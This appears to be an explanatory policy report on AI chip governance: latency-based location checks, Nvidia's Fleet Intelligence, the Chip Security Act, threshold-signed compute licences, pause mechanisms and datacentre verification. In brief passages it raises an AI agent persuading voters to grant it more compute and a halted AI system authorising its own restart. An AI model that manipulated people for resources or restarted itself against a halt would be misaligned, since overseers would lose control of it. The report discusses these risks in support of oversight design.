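Satellite positioning is unsuitable because the signals are too weak to get through datacentre walls and are easy to fake. Internet addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the chips could be elsewhere, with their traffic passing through a Chinese relay.

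IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that the most promising approach was to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new, an old recorded reply would fail.
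4. The landmark converts the time into a distance.

The message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds (ms) after the request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

This is only an upper limit. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip in the next street could also take 10 ms to reply. Its owner can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can never seem closer than it is. A fast reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is.

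Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a message sent over fibre from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 ms to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. A relay in Singapore could give the chip a local internet address, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. Even a direct radio link, at about 300,000 km per second, would take 17 ms.

Several landmarks give a better estimate, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. The method works less well near borders. Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius, and Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a 2 ms reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out a site in China.

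The reply to a location check shows where the chip's key is, even if the chip is elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer with the key in Malaysia and send the chip to China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by the physical differences between them instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

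A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The landmark would then get no reply, but the same would happen if the chip were broken, in storage or behind a faulty network connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an insecure check is still useful as an early warning, which seems right for large shipments. One chip failing to reply is weak evidence of smuggling, but if 500 chips sold to the same company stop replying, BIS knows where to send an inspector.

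### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of its chips. Early reports described the feature as an optional update. According to TRT World, Nvidia had demonstrated it privately, and it estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers. The service became generally available in May 2026.

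The operator installs an open-source program on its servers. According to CafeF, the program collects each chip's power use, temperature, hardware condition and configuration, along with network delays, and the chip signs the data with a certificate built in at the factory. The data then go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read this information but can't change how the chip works.

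TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two. Reports from H100s, which are Hopper chips, may therefore be easier to falsify. The limitation might be in the service rather than the chip, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

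On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

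Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 datacentre chips. That equals about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, and less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in two years. The new requirement should increase coverage, but Nvidia has not said when it will apply or exactly how auditors will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalties for operators that refuse.

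Nvidia could stop selling to an operator that refuses, but Nvidia would lose revenue. The threat might be enough to persuade companies that want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would install the software if this helped customers get approval. A shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment has no such incentive. It also may not be a neocloud, in which case the requirement would not apply.

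The same data could help enforce a compute limit, but all of it goes to Nvidia, so operators would have to trust their supplier with information they hide from one another. Monitoring software can also leak data. Lava found the B300s through another Nvidia monitoring tool that operators had left open to the internet. The tool exposed more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organisations, including how busy the chips were at that moment.

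### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would put location checks into US law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, though only "to the maximum extent practicable".

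The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It could be a signal from the chip, an inspection of the site or a sworn statement by the company, according to the news site Infobae, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The act's effect depends on which option Commerce chooses, because some are much weaker than others. For example, a company willing to smuggle chips would probably also be willing to sign a false statement.

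*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for calling for "periodic" audits. An operator that knows the date of an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so Rehman wants some visits to be random or at very short notice, as with nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the problem of advance warning applies to any inspection. However, the word "periodic" does not prevent Commerce from adding surprise visits.

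The revised bill also gave Commerce more time. The table uses the deadlines Rehman quotes and assumes the act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date under the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
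| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce judges them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

These are maximum times, so Commerce could act sooner. Under the reporting rule, BIS would have to be told whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place and the problem wasn't fixed within a reasonable time. Disconnecting a chip would then be a much less attractive way to cheat, because it would trigger a report.

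The March version also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. The record would be a good starting point for a capacity limit, since inspectors could compare the chips in a building with those recorded there. It would not include chips made in China or chips that never left the United States.

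Supporters tried to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it on 3 December 2026. Her sources said the text had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the defence bill, and Congress, which has passed one every year for half a century, still had to pass it. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the final version may still let Commerce choose the method.

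### Cost and feasibility

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year:

lowest yearly cost = 100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

highest yearly cost = 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

The estimates are compatible only if the cheaper system uses existing servers, as the H100 demonstration did with Google's cloud. Even the highest estimate would come to only $12.50 per chip per year if the landmarks checked a million chips.

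*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of finding chips and rates delay-based checks and physical inspections as the two best. CSET's accompanying cost-benefit analysis, which Infobae dates to September 2026, found delay-based checks more cost-effective but recommended adding a small number of inspections. This combination makes sense because a landmark can check thousands of chips repeatedly at little extra cost, while an inspector can notice that a chip is missing even though its key still responds to checks.

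The industry has questioned whether the checks would work. In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility study before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account, saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this or reply to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in presenting the act as practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence that Nvidia could comply.

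Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that the basic method is workable. The company told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could identify the country a chip was in, and a year later it decided to require the software for US government audits. But Fleet Intelligence has mainly run at companies that chose to install it, so its adoption is weak evidence of how well it would catch a determined smuggler. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that cheap ways of locating chips have been in commercial use for many years, but those users probably had little reason to fake a location either.

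### What a location leaves out

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but location checks still address smuggling. Remote renting is a separate way around the export controls, which the remote-access threshold deals with.

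IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and purpose as separate things to verify. Later versions of the controls may try to cover more of them. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for an assessment of ways to verify whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. Detecting illegal access would require information about users, which a delay measurement cannot provide.

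Hoefer also fears that honest companies would carry most of the burden, including false alarms, while smugglers found ways around the system. Rudometkin had a similar complaint about the new export rules, telling Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another set of compliance requirements.

### Why China objects

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to a report of the meeting quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors.

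As Transformer points out, delay-based checks need neither, and the act does not require them. The Chinese concern about what might come next is more reasonable. IAPS's original proposal suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow chips found in restricted places. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 version of the act included a study of further mechanisms that Commerce could later make compulsory, such as "functionality throttling". A company that can update a chip's firmware to add a location check could add a restriction the same way.

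China also cannot independently check the results. It could measure the delays from its own landmarks, but it would still depend on Nvidia to say which key belongs to which chip, and on Nvidia's firmware to protect that key. Publishing the monitoring program's code does not remove this dependence, because the program runs on top of the firmware and sends its data to Nvidia's servers. The check is also one-sided, since the United States would learn where American chips were in other countries without China learning anything about the chips in American datacentres.

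An agreement between rivals would at least require both sides to run landmarks, receive the same results and have their own chips checked. Both would also need a way to verify the link between keys and chips without relying on the manufacturer's word.

Countries outside the dispute may also have doubts about a tracking mandate. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that it would make American technology look controlled by the US government. Some buyers might then prefer Huawei, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer compared them. The concern is probably less serious while buyers have no equally good alternative, but the mandate would give them more reason to develop one.

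### Foster's proposal for licences

Under the Chip Security Act, BIS would learn that a chip was in the wrong country but would not be able to switch it off. If the chip were in China, BIS would have little chance of getting it back. It could investigate the exporter and refuse further shipments, but the chip's new owner could keep using it.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, which could make smuggled chips useless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foster's party will control both houses of Congress from January. That may help the bill, but support is far from certain, since Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches and the engineering is less mature than for location checks.

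If the US government alone issued the licences, it would also gain the power that China's regulator accused Nvidia of building into its chips.

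## Licences signed by several parties

Several governments could share the power to license chips, so that none of them could issue or refuse licences alone. Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips with embedded off-switches, but mentions countries in an international agreement as one option and lists joint approval by several parties as future work. The cryptography for joint approval already exists, but the parties would have to decide how many of them must sign and whose limit applies when they disagree.

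### How several parties make one signature

In the simplest method, described for FlexHEG updates, the device stores every party's public key and checks that at least k of the n parties have signed. With a threshold signature, the parties hold shares of one private key, and any k of them can produce a signature together. The chip then needs only one public key and does not have to count signatures.

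The method relies on hiding a number in a curve. Suppose the private key is 7 and three of five parties must sign. The parties' shares are points on a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The five shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Any three points determine the curve, but two do not. Parties 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key like this:

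key = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Real keys have about 77 digits. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. Because the key is a weighted sum of the shares, each party can calculate its part of a signature from its own share. The parts add up to a valid signature, so nobody has to assemble the key.

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to do this with two rounds of messages. For a compute licence, it would work as follows:

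1. The parties create their shares and publish the matching public key, which the manufacturer builds into the chips.
2. An operator sends the parties a licence request.
3. In the first round, each party that approves picks secret random numbers for this signature and sends out a commitment, a value that fixes the numbers without revealing them.
4. In the second round, each of these parties combines its key share, its secret numbers, everyone's commitments and the text of the licence into a partial signature.
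5. A coordinator adds up at least k partial signatures. The chip checks the result like any other signature.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, but Petrie's main design checks ECDSA signatures, so the designers would have to change the circuit or use another threshold method. Official standards are also at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST published its call for submissions in January 2026 (Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*) and was still holding preview talks in October.

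A FROST signature does not show which parties took part. Rivals might prefer separate signatures, which leave a record of who approved each licence. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses separate signatures to decide who may restart a halted AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). When two signatures were required, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts made with a single stolen key. This mainly confirms that the software counts signatures correctly, since one key cannot supply two people's signatures. On chips, a single threshold signature would save space, especially in Petrie's design with thousands of separate blocks.

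### How many parties should have to sign

If k of n signatures are required, any k colluding or compromised holders can authorise a licence, and n − k + 1 refusals can block one. Suppose there are five parties. Each has a 5% chance of losing its key to an attacker and a 95% chance of being reachable when a licence is due, and these events are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs three, four or five keys:

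chance of a forged licence = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block a licence | Chance an attacker can sign | Chance the parties can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 22.6% | Over 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 77.4% |

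A single authority would have a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 95% chance of being reachable, so requiring three of five signatures is better on both counts. Requiring all five protects best against theft, but the parties would often be unable to sign. If licences needed daily renewal, the parties would fail to renew them on about 83 days a year if all five had to sign, and on about one day every 2.4 years if only three did. Licences that last several days would cover short gaps.

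### When the parties fail together

These figures are far too optimistic if one event can compromise several keys. Suppose three of the five parties are allies that keep their keys in the same type of hardware, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it. An attacker who finds it gets three keys at once, so the 3-of-5 rule fails 5% of the time, just as a single key would. The allies could also agree to license their own chips and refuse everyone else's. Similarly, five companies in one country are not independent if their government can order all of them to sign.

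Software that all the parties share has the same effect. A 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every key raises the failure rate of 3-of-5 signing from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, deal with a related problem, in which several AI models vote on proposed changes to cloud systems. They measure how often two models make mistakes on the same cases, using a correlation ρ that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. If two parties each fail with probability p, then:

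chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two parties each fail with probability 5%, the chance that both fail is 0.25% when the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0, but 1.2% when ρ is only 0.2. Without better evidence, He and Yu assume that models from the same family may fail together every time, so they require a mixture of families. Their mixed panels approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. These results are little evidence about governments, and nobody has a record of stolen treaty keys from which to estimate ρ. The same precaution still makes sense for key holders, who should use different hardware and software. Close allies should perhaps count as one party.

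### Combining different limits

The parties may also disagree about how much computation to allow. Suppose parties A to E are setting A's yearly budget. A would allow itself 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B and C would allow 8 × 10²⁵, D would allow 6 × 10²⁵, and E, which wants to hold A back, would allow only 1 × 10²⁵.

| Rule | Largest budget A can get | E's power to hold A back |
|---|---|---|
| Every party must agree | 1 × 10²⁵ | E can reduce the budget to zero by refusing |
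| Any party may permit | Whatever A wants, since A can permit itself | None |
| A majority decides | 8 × 10²⁵ | E needs two other parties to help it |
| The lowest ceiling applies | 1 × 10²⁵ | E can reduce the budget to zero by setting a ceiling of zero |

Requiring unanimity and applying the lowest ceiling give E the same power. With the lowest-ceiling rule, however, the parties can set their ceilings in advance, so one that goes offline does not block every licence. If any one party can grant a licence, A is completely protected, but the five parties themselves face no limit. This rule would still be useful against thieves and smugglers who cannot get a licence from any of them.

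Requiring every ceiling to apply equally to all parties would discourage sabotage, but less so if E has few chips. At the chip speed assumed for the four operators, 10,000 chips can perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If E had that many chips, it could propose 1.3 × 10²⁶ as a common ceiling without reducing its own output, while a rival with 100,000 chips would lose 90% of its output.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what happens by default. When the parties vote on a new restriction, a refusal leaves the old rules in place. Aarne and Petrie point out that, under unanimity, the most risk-tolerant party then decides how strict the rules are. When the parties vote on renewing a licence, a refusal stops the chips, so the most cautious or hostile party decides whether they keep running. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring unanimity to change the rules but only a majority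 to extend the current ones.

Some parties can hold more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes on their own. If a change needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes (they give n − k, which is one too few). Smaller states could share a vote as a group.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved the workload. This would give E a veto over each of A's projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that approving workloads may require substantial access to the developer's algorithms, so E might learn A's methods and still refuse approval.

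### The Resourced Authority model

Equal votes ignore how much each party has at stake. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system that takes account of both the number of supporters and how strongly they feel. They designed it for the people affected by one AI agent, such as an agent that allocates a city's resources. In each period, verified participants spend a special voting currency for or against letting the agent run. If supporters contribute x₁, x₂ and so on, and objectors contribute z₁, z₂ and so on:

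support: S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

opposition: S⁻ = (√z₁ + √z₂ + …)²

The agent may run only if it meets three conditions:

- It is within safety limits that outside evaluators have certified.
- S⁺ is at least H⁰, a minimum level of support.
- S⁺ − S⁻ is at least κ_start if the agent is not yet running, or the lower figure κ_halt if it is.

If the gate is closed, the computing budget β is zero. If it is open:

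β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

In this formula, ρ is a function that converts net support into computing power, and μ sets how generous the conversion is. Γ is a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. Support is (5 × √4)² = 100 and opposition is (√36)² = 36. The supporters win by 64, although they contributed only 20 in total. If κ_start were 50 and κ_halt 30, the agent could start. The objector could have prevented the start by contributing more than 50, but would have to contribute more than 70 to stop the agent once it was running.

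The square roots favour large groups, so a person can gain influence by pretending to be several people. If the objector posed as two people who gave 18 each, opposition would double to 72. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this by verifying identities. Among states, verification would not be enough, because five allies are separate states and could together outvote a rival that cared far more about the outcome.

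After each period's vote, the slow loop described earlier records the result in a signed licence that names the model, its budget and the dates, and the fast loop enforces the licence on the chip, even offline. The votes matter only if whoever holds the signing key respects them, so Chandra and colleagues treat the key holder as the real authority. They suggest that the holder be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives with a threshold key.

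Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, because they consider a market inappropriate for it and want the safety ceiling to take priority. This exclusion covers much of what compute caps are meant to prevent. The model might help rivals divide a budget that they already consider safe, but it could not help them determine how large a safe budget is. It also does not prevent an AI agent from persuading the voters to give it more computing power. The paper proves its results for idealised participants and does not report a trial with real ones.

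### Looking after the keys

With a 3-of-5 key, losing three shares would make it impossible to issue any more licences. Backups reduce this risk but create more copies that could be stolen. Most signing would also have to be automatic, because 100,000 of Petrie's chips need a billion signatures per round, which would take three billion partial signatures. Officials could approve a budget but not read every request, so an attacker who controlled the signing software could get licences signed without stealing the key. Each party's signing computer should therefore keep its own count of the computation it has approved and stop signing at the agreed budget.

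A party might leave the agreement or discover that a spy has copied its key. If each party has its own key, the others can revoke the affected one from a given date. Fernandez's software still accepts signatures made before that date but rejects later ones. An offline chip would not receive the revocation over a network, and its owner might not want to load it. The authority could include the updated list of keys in the chip's next licence, unless the keys are wired into the circuit.

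With a threshold key, the remaining parties can create new shares of the same private key, so the chips keep the same public key. However, the old shares still work with one another, so three former holders who had secretly kept theirs could go on signing licences.

### Revoked, reused and secret licences

An offline chip may never receive an "off" signal, so revoking its licence means not renewing it. The chip can still use up its remaining allowance. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips with a week's allowance left could perform another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

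Owners can also save an unused allowance, so if the parties want all chips to stop by a certain date, each chip needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down.

Reusing an old licence, known as a replay attack, would defeat revocation. Petrie's chips use random numbers to prevent this, while Fernandez's software rejects any approval that is too old or whose identification number it has already accepted. The age limit alone would allow reuse within the permitted period, but combining it with the number check means the software has to store only recent approvals instead of keeping every one forever.

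If the parties sign a licence separately, an operator might try to combine one party's approval of a small job with another's approval of a large one. To prevent this, all parties must sign exactly the same text, including the chip's random number, the allowance and the expiry date.

A party could also sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all parties agree to stricter rules, but one secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own datacentres. This works if one signature is enough for an extension. If three of five signatures are required, the cheating party needs two accomplices. At least one party also has to sign both documents, because any two groups of three share at least one member.

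A signature is itself evidence that someone signed, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. One proposal, not yet worked out in detail, is to keep each key in a secure device that gives every signature a serial number, so that a missing number would indicate a hidden signature.

### Emergency stops

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licensing as a "pause button" because governments could halt AI development by not renewing licences. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three parties would have to refuse to sign, and each chip would keep running until its allowance ran out.

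Shorter licences make a pause take effect sooner, but give the parties less time to settle a dispute before the chips stop by accident. A possible compromise is to make short pauses easier to start than long ones. Chips could normally require four of five signatures, but only three once their last licence had been expired for three days. Two worried parties could then stop the chips for three days by refusing to sign, but would need a third to continue the pause.

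Chandra and colleagues want a stop to be a pause followed by a fair review. They think an instant kill switch would be less acceptable to operators and easier to misuse. Fernandez requires named people to sign for a restart so that a halted AI system cannot authorise its own restart.

### The off-switch as a weapon

A state could use shared licensing to disable its rivals' chips even if nobody steals a key. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign anyone else's renewals. If every party had to sign, its rivals' chips would stop working while its own kept running. A less extreme state might threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions on trade or territory.

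The signers would also be targets. An attacker would have to compromise k of them to run forbidden work, but would only have to disable n − k + 1 to stop everybody's chips. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a cyberattack that disabled one government office would stop them all. Technical studies can miss these problems. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess whether enforcement methods are feasible but leave out disputes over sovereignty.

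Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to keep a single party from making demands of the others by refusing to sign. One is to let a majority extend licences, though if there are only three blocs, two could still make demands of the third. A stronger protection is to accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But each of those states could then license its own chips without limit, and smaller countries would need at least one of them to be friendly.

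Another response is to use the baseline ruleset described earlier, which would let hospitals and ordinary businesses keep operating during a political dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect this ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions. Major states would also probably refuse to risk being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

If frontier AI endangers everyone, a veto could even be desirable, because development would then need every major party's consent. The veto might be tolerable if it covered research chips and not chips that run finished models. But a government that thinks its rivals would use the veto to catch up will not find this argument persuasive.

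Finally, Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will control AI anyway if they consider it as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that shared control could be less one-sided than, for instance, US export rules. Shared control may appeal to countries that depend on American chips, but it offers much less to a country that can make its own.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If a state finds a way to defeat the enforcement, its rivals' chips remain restricted while it pulls ahead. If the agreement only requires each party to prove what its chips have done, the other parties can respond as soon as they detect cheating.

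## Checking a rival's datacentre: network taps and re-run workloads

An operator that proves what its chips have done risks exposing its code, data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are what its rivals would most like to copy. Most proposals therefore begin with a confidential declaration, in which the operator or its government (the prover) states what the operator's machines computed. A rival state or an international body (the verifier) checks the declaration while learning as little else as possible.

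### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four claims to check:

- The prover really ran the workloads it declared.
- Those workloads obey the rules.
- The declared datacentres did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no large undeclared datacentres.

An operator that cheats will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check, so the system is only as reliable as its weakest check. The verifier only has to look for undeclared datacentres to enforce a cap on how many chips each party owns, but it has to check all four claims to enforce a cap on the size of training runs.

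Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could check all four claims without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | AI chips sign records of the work they ran | Rivals may distrust the chips, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The most revealing connections are the hardest to tap |
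| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use or similar signals, and the declared work has to account for the readings | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in private | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

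The layers can reinforce one another. A state would need engineers to defeat a network tap, for example, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But automation could shrink these teams, and strict secrecy within a project would weaken the three layers that depend on people.

RAND released the study as a working paper, before formal peer review. It concludes that states could set up the personnel layers with little preparation, but that provers will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

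### Where to place a network tap

A network tap copies data as it passes along a connection. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but miss more.

| Position | Traffic it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each accelerator | Data exchanged with memory and neighbouring chips | Calculations inside the chip |
| Edge of each server | Data exchanged with other servers | Data that the server's own chips exchange with one another |
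| Edge of the datacentre | Prompts, answers and files that enter or leave | Everything that stays inside, including a complete training run |

Taps on individual accelerators would need to handle terabytes of data per second and would require redesigned hardware, since Nvidia's NVLink is proprietary and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. Taps at the edge of a server are more practical because network cards and switches are separate parts with more open specifications. A large training run has to send data between servers constantly, although a job that fits on one server does not.

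Even a server-level tap cannot keep all the traffic, because at 100 gigabytes per second it would collect 8.64 million gigabytes a day. Keeping a random millionth of the traffic would reduce that to 8.64 gigabytes a day.

Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could use such samples:

1. The taps record random pieces of traffic, including kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator what to calculate.
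2. A facility that both sides trust re-runs some of the kernels, to check that the prover's chips interpret instructions in the way the verifier believes.
3. The facility compares the samples with the declared code, to check that the machines ran that code and nothing else.

Nobody has solved the last step, checking that the declared code matches the traffic. The facility could work out what traffic the code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Encryption complicates this, because the prover would have to give the facility its keys or leave the traffic unencrypted.

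### Re-running part of a workload

The idea of checking training runs for compliance by repeating random samples of them comes from a 2023 proposal by Shavit. It relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that developers save at intervals during training. A check could work as follows:

1. The prover declares its code, data and checkpoints. It gives the verifier only a short fingerprint of each, which prevents it from changing them later.
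2. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
3. For each pair, the prover sends the earlier checkpoint, the code and the relevant training data to the trusted facility.
4. The facility repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

For inference, the facility repeats randomly chosen prompts instead.

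Both sides have to guard the facility. The verifier supplies and secures the computers so the prover cannot fake a result. The prover controls the outer rooms and every outgoing connection, and checks that staff do not carry data out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". One difficulty is that the verifier may need the same type of chip as the prover, which the prover's country may have designed.

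A successful re-run does not prove that the declared training took place, because a prover might construct false records that also pass. It could join records from two different runs. If a declaration had 1,000 segments and only one false join, 30 random checks would find the join 3% of the time. The verifier therefore needs tests that use little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

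Other tests make false records harder to prepare. The parties can require random starting weights and a random order of training data, so that the prover cannot arrange either to produce a chosen result. The facility can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data, as a genuine checkpoint should. A prover might still submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data, so the facility has to inspect the code. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and some of the defences do not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

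Re-running declared work cannot uncover work that the prover left out, so the verifier also compares the declared work with the time the chips were running. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 30 days at 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per hour, the speed assumed for the four operators. The prover declares 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the re-runs support its claim.

chip-hours available = 100,000 × 720 = 72 million

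chip-hours accounted for = 9.3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 64.6 million

The missing 7.4 million chip-hours, about 10% of the total, would be enough for 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work. With the same gap every month, the prover could secretly complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about nine months. But an honest prover would leave the same gap if its software ran 10% more slowly than the verifier assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover make its software more efficient, although a rival might not welcome this help.

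### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

A verifier could monitor the datacentre's connections to the outside world instead of tapping every server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving the datacentre. The main aim is to stop a prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

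The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. It changes completely if one character of the data changes, and nobody can calculate the data from it. The device hashes the contents of messages, such as prompts and answers, but not their headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information.

1. A component called the warden replaces header fields that could contain a hidden message, such as port numbers, with random values. It also releases data packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
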